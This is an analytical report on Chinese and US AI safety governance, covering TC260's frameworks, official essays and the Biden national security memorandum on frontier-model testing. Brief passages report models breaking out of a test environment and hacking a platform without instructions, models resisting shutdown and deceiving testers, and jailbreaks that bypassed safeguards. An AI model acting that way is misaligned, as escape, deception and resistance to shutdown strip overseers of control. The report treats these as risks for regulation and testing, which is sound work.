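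In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment say they think version 2.0 of the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. If they are right, the framework is more than diplomacy and could be a preview of future rules. They add that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. In their view China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk", though the framework's technical detail may mean that Beijing is beginning to take safety more seriously than its earlier slogans implied.

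### What changed in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. It contains the first article on AI in a Chinese law of that rank. The article commits the state to support research into AI theory and algorithms and the use of AI in cybersecurity, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety regulation. It gives AI companies no new duties and creates no power to stop a model, but ministries could cite it when they write binding rules.

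China has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then in 2025 replaced it with a broader promise to work on legislation for the healthy development of AI. Xi had asked for AI laws at the Politburo session that April, so the leadership hasn't dropped the idea. As of late 2026, though, China still regulates AI through separate measures for particular services. CAICT describes the system as a chain of algorithm filing, safety assessment and enforcement campaigns.

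TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre among the drafting bodies. The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is unusually urgent in tone for a standards committee. According to the preface, AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and AI systems are beginning to improve themselves recursively. The preface also raises the question of whether the technology could move beyond human prediction and control. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

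The framework also calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), although it describes preventing safety risks as both its starting point and its goal. This again reflects the principle of coordinating development and security. The framework is still guidance, meant to build consensus on good practice.

### Does this prove that catastrophic risk comes second?

The argument that China ranks AI safety below political control rests on how differently it regulates the two. China can keep a chatbot off the market because of what it might tell people about the Party, and its filing system does this routinely. TC260 has warned since 2024 that AI could spread weapons knowledge, yet companies decide for themselves what to do about it. A general dislike of regulation can't explain the difference, because the same regulator has written detailed rules for chatbots. The US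 government also has rules on ideological bias in the models it buys, but China applies its political conditions to every public chatbot.

But catastrophic-risk testing could also just be newer. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing, and it is difficult to set a passing standard for an undefined risk. CAICT reports that the industry has no agreed safety benchmarks and that companies struggle to estimate how likely AI is to contribute to a biological or chemical attack. Nearly all its examples of models resisting shutdown or deceiving their testers come from experiments on American models. Sheehan and Singer likewise judge that China is behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

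Chinese guidance has also turned into rules before. Four months after the first framework appeared, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and by the autumn of 2025 standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States. The comparable US framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is also voluntary.

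The history of the content rules weakens the "too new to test" explanation, though. The government made safety assessment compulsory in August 2023, TC260 published its technical requirements six months later, and the national standard took effect only in November 2025. Officials imposed the duty first and spent more than two years working out the test, and nothing obvious stopped them from doing the same for weapons.

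A basic test wouldn't require much new science either. TC260 could add weapons knowledge as a 32nd risk, require 50 questions on it, and apply the existing 95% refusal rate. This test would be crude, since it wouldn't cover loss of control or prevent someone from retraining an open-source model to stop refusing. But it would give a regulator a clear reason to hold back a dangerous chatbot, and it would add little to the work companies already do.

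The Cyberspace Administration is better equipped to judge political content than pathogens, and a badly designed test could block legitimate medical research or give false reassurance. These problems may justify delaying a testing requirement, but it is harder to see why they would justify having none. The regulator could require companies to do their own testing and report the results, as they already do for content.

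The guidance that became binding, or came close, better shows the regulator's priorities. In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 warned that users could become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI. By January 2026 the Cyberspace Administration had published draft rules for AI companions, according to CAICT. This shows that a risk with little direct connection to Party rule can move quickly from advice towards law. The regulator had time to draft new binding rules and chose to cover companions rather than pathogens, perhaps because millions of people already use companions and nobody is known to have used a Chinese chatbot to make a biological weapon.

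In March 2026 the industry ministry asked for comments on 121 planned industry standards. One covers security when companies use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026) links to the notice. The standard is relevant to cyber harm because it could make AI agents harder to hijack. Of the 2026 steps towards binding standards, it comes closest to addressing the larger risks in the framework, but it is still far from a test of whether a model is too dangerous to release.

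Voluntary work has gone further than the binding rules. CAICT helped an industry alliance publish a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, which 22 companies have signed. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done in six areas, including research on frontier safety. However, the alliance's own safety benchmark covers content, data and ethics.

In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website, 央广网. If testing for these fairly ordinary problems is incomplete, a working release test for biological or loss-of-control risks is very unlikely to exist.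 His remark fits the immaturity explanation because it shows that the shortage of tests is not limited to catastrophic risks.

On balance, the two instruments are good evidence that China gives political control priority over reducing catastrophic risk. The filing system slows companies down and costs them money in a race the government badly wants to win. Beijing accepts this to control what chatbots tell people, but it has not yet accepted a similar burden to reduce catastrophic risk.

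The evidence that competition also comes first is weaker. It rests mostly on the "first priority" wording and on Sheehan and Singer's judgement, and there is no public case of officials finding a dangerous capability in a model and releasing it anyway to keep up with the United States. If these priorities change, it will probably be through the grading standard. Regulators could require a test at its highest levels and reject the filing of any model that fails.

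## What Chinese security officials and Party journals said about AI in 2026

The Ministry of State Security, which oversees China's intelligence services and secret police, has warned the public about AI since 2023. In an April 2026 article for *Qiushi*, its minister, Chen Yixin, listed rivalry over AI among the threats to China. He then wrote an essay entirely about AI, published on 13 September in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. The essay was one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI so far, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

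Chen listed six risks and put the threat to political security first. Two months later, in November, *Qiushi* published an essay in which a different author warned that AI might threaten human survival. If China's leaders changed their minds between the two, that would weaken the claim that they put political control ahead of catastrophic risk.

### Chen Yixin's September essay

Chen begins by calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition" (in Cowhig's translation) and a new field of rivalry among major powers. He then goes through eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI, starting with its role as a strategic industry and the policy of self-reliance, followed by the well-being of humanity. The risks come next, and then the remedies. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, linked the essay to the current Five-Year Plan's goal of modernising the national security system.

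On policy, Chen's rule for weighing progress against safety is that innovation is the primary driving force and security is the baseline (底线), which in Chinese official language means a limit that nobody may cross. An official who follows the rule lets development go ahead by default and steps in when something crosses the limit, so the rule's effect depends heavily on where the limit is set. The filing rules set it in great detail for chatbot answers, down to the number of test questions, but regulators have published no such limit for dangerous capabilities.

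Chen's six risks, in his order, are:

1. AI threatens political security. By June 2026 AI models in China handled over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text they process) a day. Hostile forces use deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. Chen calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks easier. Attackers can find software flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and carry out complex intrusions with less skill and money, which endangers critical infrastructure.
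3. AI helps spies and causes leaks. Foreign agencies use it to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information, while some Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use it to hold others back. They invoke national security to justify blacklists and technology controls, and they monopolise standards.
5. AI strains the way officials govern society. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
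6. AI is changing war. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped with intelligence, target identification and decisions.

The order matches the doctrine, in which the Party's rule is the foundation of all other security. Chen introduces the scale of AI use in China under political security, as the setting in which hostile forces spread rumours. He could instead have used that scale to explain why a faulty model might hurt a lot of people.

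Five of the six risks Chen lists involve an adversary. The exception is strained social governance, the only one he treats through risk logic, as a set of conditions that officials must manage. Nyman's finding that the threats in Chinese security texts are not mainly foreign fits this list only partly, though the people "with ulterior motives" whom Chen mentions under political security could be Chinese citizens. Chen also counts foreign technology controls as a security risk, which puts losing access to advanced chips on the same list as an attack on the power grid.

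Cyberattack is the only catastrophic risk among the six on the list, which omits biological and chemical weapons. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI is used for both attack and defense. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

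Chen's list of main risks doesn't include loss of control either. His essay discusses Xi's statements at length and may well repeat Xi's line that AI must remain under human control, but the closest Chen comes to the risk of losing that control is a warning about "lobster" and similar open-source AI agents, which became a craze in China in the first half of 2026. He worries that an outsider could use them to take over the user's device or steal data. He doesn't discuss an agent that acts against its user's intentions on its own.

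Chen discussed algorithmic bias and the misuse of personal data, which are not core concerns for an intelligence service. His job as security minister, dealing with spies and subversion, therefore may not explain why he left out loss of control. The idea was also familiar by then, because Xi had spoken about preventing loss of control in July and *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, had discussed a case of it in August.

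### What Chen wants done

Chen's proposals are more useful for catastrophic risk than his list. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning. He also wants faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

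A law on research would fill a gap in the filing rules, which don't cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where a model might first escape human control. Security reviews could also become a way to block models, although Chen may have a narrower purpose in mind, such as checking for foreign components or data leaks.

Chen also makes proposals meant to help China compete. He calls for more work on the basic principles of AI and on computing chips and software, and he opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". He never suggests in the essay that China should hold back its own models.

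### Beijing's answer to the American calls to slow down

The day before Chen's essay came out, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published one arguing that leading laboratories must slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports Amodei's prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Amodei also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, but he accepted that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

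Chen did not mention any of this, and Business Standard found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. Other officials answered the essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development instead. The commerce ministry also responded, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

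State media were blunter. The *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Three days later Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China. In its own investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Global Times accepted that some safety concerns about AI are legitimate and need global discussion. But it pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to go public, and concluded that they really aimed to keep dominating the market.

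Beijing had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Amodei asked for China's cooperation and for continued chip controls against China in the same essay, so accepting both would have meant agreeing to slow down while behind. Guo could still have rejected those terms and proposed others, such as a slowdown that both countries adopt and each can verify. He didn't, and his reported remarks did not address whether the danger Amodei described was real.

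The episode is one of the few in 2026 in which reducing catastrophic risk clearly conflicted with keeping up in the AI race, and Beijing chose to keep up. The choice required little of Beijing, which only had to reject a foreign company's proposal. President Trump also played down the calls that weekend, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", so China had no American government offer to refuse.

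### Loss of control in the Party press before November

Chinese official media had discussed losing control of AI several times before the November essay. In January, *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for timely improvements to measures that prevent loss of control. Xinhua's commentary on the speech praised this point, but the dangers it described were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, which regulators already face with ordinary software. "Loss of control" (失控) in such a text can simply mean that a technology has developed faster than its regulation.

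A *People's Daily* commentary of 6 August, which Xinhua republished, discussed OpenAI's admission that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal safety test and hacked into the infrastructure of an open-source AI platform. The commentator, Meng Fanzhe, stressed that the models had carried out the whole attack without instructions, which is what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control.

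Meng then used the incident to argue for Chinese technology. According to the commentary, safety guardrails kept the platform's engineers from using several closed models to analyse the attack, so they finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-source model running on their own machines. Meng concluded that open-source models help to build stronger defences. That may be true for forensic work, but nobody can recall an open-source model that turns out to be dangerous.

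The commentary also mentions a compulsory national standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents. The Chinese verb (下达) suggests that authorities had commissioned the standard, not that it was already in force. A compulsory standard for agents would be a notable step, since the standard behind the chatbot filing test is formally only a recommendation. It would be relevant to loss of control if it required developers to show that an agent can't escape from a test environment, but much less relevant if it covered only passwords and permissions.

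Not everyone writing for Party journals shared the worry. In June *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published an article by Yang Jianlei, one of three scholars it had invited to discuss AI. Yang called panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and argued that AI is a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. A few weeks later, the OpenAI incident showed that a model can break out of a test environment without being conscious.

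### The November essay in Qiushi

*Qiushi* published "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance" on 16 November, in a column on AI. The byline gives the name Qing Yuan, without a post or institution. Party journals often use pen names for in-house writing, and Qing Yuan may be one.

In a paragraph on risks that cross borders, Qing Yuan describes forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026, and military systems whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan calls it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and that there might even be major security risks that threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no single country can handle such risks alone. Elsewhere, the essay says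 advanced agents already show complex signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes their abilities hard to predict with existing tests.

The disputed term is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), the process during which AI might develop those unexpected goals. Some English accounts translate it as "intelligence explosion", which AI researchers use for a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster and faster. The usual Chinese term for that is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which uses the word for a literal explosion. *Baofa* can describe a volcano erupting, an epidemic breaking out or a sudden surge, so "a surge in intelligence" is a safer translation. The Chinese term could refer to runaway self-improvement or just to the current burst of progress.

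The stronger reading is plausible because Qing Yuan writes about agents that evolve on their own. TC260's September framework had also raised recursive self-improvement, so the idea had already appeared in an official document. The two translations differ on how AI would reach the dangerous point, but both contain explicit warnings about escape and human survival.

The proposals are far milder than the warning:

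- developing and sharing tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and identify deepfakes, and using AI itself for safety testing and emergency response;
- letting each country choose its own way of regulating, with room for industry to experiment and red lines that nobody may cross;
- laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control;
- computing power, training and lightweight applications for developing countries;
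- long-term dialogue on subjects such as autonomous weapons;
- cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

Qing Yuan wants innovation and risk control to advance together, and does not ask anyone to slow down. The passage on human control follows Xi's July speech almost word for word, as does the attack on overstretching national security that comes right after it. The warning about human survival is the most original part of the essay, because it goes further than the parts of the speech that Xinhua highlighted. The remedies are mostly established policy.

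Qing Yuan's last proposal is to start with easy subjects, such as flood warnings, because hostile blocs can't agree on much at present. This is sensible diplomacy, but a frontier model could escape its developers before governments have built enough trust to cooperate on harder subjects. The essay doesn't explain how cooperation on flood warnings would lead to cooperation on escaping models.

### Who speaks for the Party

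A speech by Xi or a decision of the Central Committee sets the line that other officials follow. A foreign ministry spokesperson gives the government's official position, usually on a narrow question and for a foreign audience. An article signed by a minister is a good guide to the ministry's priorities, and Chen is very unlikely to have published his without approval. None of these creates a legal duty for a company. The *Global Times* has much less authority than any of them and often takes a harsher tone than the government.

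*Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, and officials across the country read it to learn what they should think, so its editors are unlikely to print a sentence about human extinction by accident. An unsigned or pseudonymous essay carries less authority than the articles the journal prints under Xi's name. Publication shows that the idea is acceptable, and perhaps that someone senior wants it discussed, but not that the leadership has adopted it.

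According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 27 November the journal's website published an extract under a new title, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face". The editors kept the survival warning but cut the whole section on remedies, so they apparently did not consider the warning a mistake.

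A more sceptical reader would point out that Qing Yuan gives the warning one sentence and spends a whole paragraph on the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay criticises unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It also praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Shanghai in 2026 on China's initiative. Warning of a danger that no country can handle alone strengthens the case for that organisation, and the essay came out in the month when China hosted the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

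Chinese officials had also used similar language abroad for some time. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) quotes an earlier Chinese appeal to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements, but the quotation is evidence that the idea predates November.

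Sheehan is probably right about the wording, because a statement that models already show signs of escape is stronger than a general appeal to avoid risks. The sceptic is probably also right about policy, since nothing in the essay would slow a Chinese laboratory down. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in early December Chinese AI experts were still rejecting the American calls and arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety work. Experts don't speak for the government, but nobody in this debate seems to have taken the November essay as a signal to reconsider.

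### The five questions, and what the texts protect

| Question | Chen's essay, September | *Qiushi* essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name catastrophic risk? | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but loss of control is not among the six risks | Cyberattacks, loss of control and a threat to human survival |
| Who is responsible? | Government departments, working together | All countries, through the United Nations and other bodies |
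| Are the duties binding? | No, but Chen wants new laws, including on research | No, but the author wants laws and red lines |
| Can anyone delay or stop a model? | No, though stronger security reviews might lead to such a power | No |
| What does it make compulsory instead? | Nothing, though it urges progress on chips and software | Nothing, though it asks for room for industry to experiment |

The November essay names the danger better than Chen does but is slightly weaker on practical matters. Chen addresses ministries that could write a law, while the November essay vaguely assigns responsibility to "all countries." Neither text makes anything compulsory, but the binding content rules remained in force throughout.

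Chinese officials seem to have used both the Party and humanity as referent objects, the things they say they are protecting, all year and chosen between them by subject and audience, rather than moved from one to the other between September and November. Chen was writing about China's security for a domestic regulator's magazine, and the referent object in that essay is mainly the Party's rule and the Chinese state, though it also mentions the well-being of humanity. Qing Yuan was writing about cooperation between states, and the referent object in the sentence about survival is clearly humanity. Xi was already talking about human control two months before Chen's essay appeared.

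The November essay also falls short of macrosecuritization, because Qing Yuan warns of a danger to humanity but asks only for dialogue, shared tools and ordinary law. The praise for the Shanghai organisation fits Vuori's point that a state speaking for humanity is also bidding for leadership. It would be stronger evidence of a shift if the Ministry of State Security added loss of control to its own list of risks, or if regulators wrote it into the standard for AI agents.

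## The US national security memorandum on AI of 2024

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It assigned named offices to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, two years before *Qiushi* warned that such models were showing signs of escape. It gave testing for catastrophic risk a larger place than any other American security directive on AI. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

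Biden had ordered the memorandum in his 2023 executive order on AI. In its *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before publication, the White House said the purpose was to "maintain our edge over rivals" while building effective safeguards. The text is nearly 40 pages long and has a classified annex. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum concentrates on frontier models and mostly ignores older kinds of AI, such as face recognition.

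### Three objectives and the argument that joins them

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI in its security agencies with appropriate safeguards, and to help build a stable international framework for governing the technology.

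Biden argued for pursuing all three goals together on the grounds that leadership and safety support each other. If the United States lost its technological edge, he argued, safety, human rights and democratic norms would erode worldwide. By keeping its lead, it could work with like-minded countries to reduce misuse and accidents. Testing models for risks would in turn help preserve American leadership.

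Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on the day the memorandum was published that "uncertainty breeds caution", so officials who doubt that a system is safe are slow to adopt it. CSIS adds that civil servants often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they don't know about, and that a clear list of forbidden uses would reassure them.

Sullivan's argument works well for reliability, since an intelligence analyst will use a translation model sooner if someone has checked its translations. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a company that discovers its model can help make a pathogen does not move faster by holding the model back. The claim that leadership makes safety possible is also incomplete, because the time a lead provides only helps if the country is willing to use some of it to be careful, and NSM-25 has no plan for doing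 so.

### What Biden wanted to protect, and from what

The memorandum is mainly meant to protect American national security. Biden also wanted to protect democratic institutions, human rights, civil liberties, privacy and the rules-based international order. The memorandum does not mention human extinction, though its definition of "AI safety" covers harm to "individuals and society", including harm from accidents and from unintended behaviour by models.

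Biden described three sources of danger: foreign competitors who might overtake the United States or steal its technology, people who misuse AI, and AI systems that cause unintended harm. He treated the competitors largely as threats, to be met with intelligence collection and protection against theft, and the other two as risks, to be managed through testing, measuring and reporting. The memorandum never names China, but CSIS reads most of it as being about how to outcompete China.

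The memorandum also treats the American government itself as a possible danger, since agencies could use AI to violate people's rights. China's doctrine has no obvious counterpart, because it defines the interests of the Party and the people as the same.

### Section 3.3, step by step

Most of the provisions on catastrophic risk are in section 3.3. They centred on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One senior official called NSM-25 the institute's "formal charter". The institute became the government's main contact for AI developers on testing.

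Developers could let AISI test new frontier models before release, after release or both. AISI led the unclassified tests, which were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". The memorandum does not define system autonomy, but the instructions for the first tests give a good idea of it. AISI was to examine whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the development and deployment of other dangerous models. Both abilities are relevant to loss of control, but the instructions do not cover resistance to correction, which is not quite the same as either.

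The memorandum assigned classified tests to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had to develop the ability to test quickly how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was responsible for nuclear and radiological risk, where realistic tests need secret data. The department had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, test it again after extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. Retesting is sensible because a test of the model as sold can understate what a determined user could get it to do.

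Classified testing for biological and chemical weapons was at an earlier stage, and Biden asked for a roadmap and a pilot project. He also told agencies to support tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA and the work that customers send to automated laboratories, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). Such screening could stop an attacker even if the developer of the AI model had never cooperated with the government.

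Every agency that tested a model had to share its results with AISI within 30 days. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The developer could ignore the recommendation and release the model. Only the nuclear provisions came close to giving the government legal control. The Energy Department had to advise the president each year whether its findings called for corrective action, including action under the Atomic Energy Act, which protects secret nuclear data.

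| Responsible office | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Build the capability for classified cyber tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to build the capability for nuclear and radiological tests | 21 February 2025 |
| AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| AISI | Issue guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks | 22 April 2025 |
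| Energy Department | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write a roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests | 22 May 2025 |
| AISI and Energy Department | Send the president their first annual findings | 21 July 2025 |
| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project for classified biological and chemical tests | 21 July 2025 |
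| White House offices | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | 17 April 2026 |

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, before any of these dates. The American Institute of Physics pointed out at the time that much of the work would depend on the next administration.

### What AISI delivered before the change of administration

AISI started with an advantage because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

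AISI had used its agreement with Anthropic before Biden signed the memorandum. AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November. The model did significantly worse than human experts on most multiple-choice questions about biological research, but sometimes did better than them when AISI gave it bioinformatics software. Publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases.

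*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called these results significant shortcomings that raised alarming questions. That is a fair description of the safeguards, but the biology result is harder to interpret, because answering research questions is only a small part of making a weapon and NIST called all its findings preliminary. Anthropic had already released the model when the public learned of the results.

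The next model tested after the signing was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out on 18 December. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The model solved 45% of AISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model. On the British institute's own challenges, o1 did worse than the best earlier model, solving 36% of the apprentice-level tasks against 46%. Overall, the two institutes found o1 about as capable as the models already on the market, though somewhat better at cryptography.

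Testers also measured how well o1 could improve other AI models. On average, it achieved 48% of the best improvement people had made, compared with 49% for the best earlier model. Of the published tests, this one came closest to measuring "system autonomy". The published summaries of both evaluations list no tests for chemical weapons or for whether a model would act maliciously on its own initiative.

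AISI set up a joint taskforce on 20 November 2024, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to carry out NSM-25. The taskforce continued after the Biden administration ended. AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by May 2026 the taskforce under it had participants from more than ten agencies.

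Five days before Biden left office, AISI published a second draft of its guidelines on misuse, described in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and recommended judging a model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already do without it. The guidelines were voluntary. The comment period ran until March, so the outgoing administration could not have finished them.

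In under three months, AISI had tested one new model under the memorandum, organised the agencies it needed and nearly completed a set of guidelines, which is quick for a new government office. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), a presentation by the agency's director five days after the signing, listed other new tasks for AISI that were still to come, including the coordination of classified weapons tests and an annual report.

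### Talent, chips, electricity and spies

The sections before 3.3 are about keeping the US lead in AI. Biden made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States lawfully, and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use "all available legal authorities" to bring in people with AI and semiconductor skills. The wording on testing is milder, as AISI was to pursue its first two tests "subject to private sector cooperation".

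Biden also wanted the United States to keep making the world's most advanced AI chips and to build the largest computing facilities. Electricity was the obvious obstacle. Sullivan said the country would risk falling behind without tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power. Its total generating capacity was then about 1,250 gigawatts. The White House chief of staff was responsible for speeding up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. As CSIS points out, Congress and the states hold most of the relevant powers, so the White House could do little except coordinate and persuade.

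According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI industry a "top-tier intelligence priority". Officials were to share what they learned with AI companies and look for points in the supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt. The committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training methods or other secrets of powerful models.

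Some of these measures also reduce catastrophic risk, since they make theft by terrorists harder too. But the stated reason was to keep the American lead. FedScoop reported Sullivan's warning that without faster use of AI in national security, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead".

CSET researcher Sam Bresnick pointed out that Biden never specified which military uses frontier models would make possible. He considered their value for military decisions and logistics still largely unproven, and noted that the memorandum did not mention the smaller models that run on drones.

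### The companion framework

On the same day, the White House published its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which set rules for the government's use of AI in national security systems. Unlike the testing section, the framework imposed hard limits, though on agencies rather than companies.

It prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

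- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

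CSIS thought the nuclear rule might also have a diplomatic purpose, since American and Chinese officials had probably discussed the subject at their AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

Other uses counted as "high-impact" and needed safeguards, including using biometrics to identify people in real time for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Two bear directly on catastrophic risk: handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons, and deploying malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Defense Department directive.

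Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system, but each agency made that judgment itself.

An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the safeguards on high-impact uses for up to a year, and could renew the waiver, for example if following the safeguards would hamper vital operations too much or seriously harm national security. Officers could not waive the prohibitions. They had to report each waiver within three days to the head of the department and the national security adviser, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

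### Criticisms and replies

According to *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), the American Civil Liberties Union objected that security agencies were "left to police themselves". The framework did ask for a reviewer who had not worked on the system, and for annual reports that were as public as possible. But the reviewer could come from the same agency. The chief AI officer also had to promote AI, check that its use followed the rules and decide on waivers, and so had reason to grant waivers generously.

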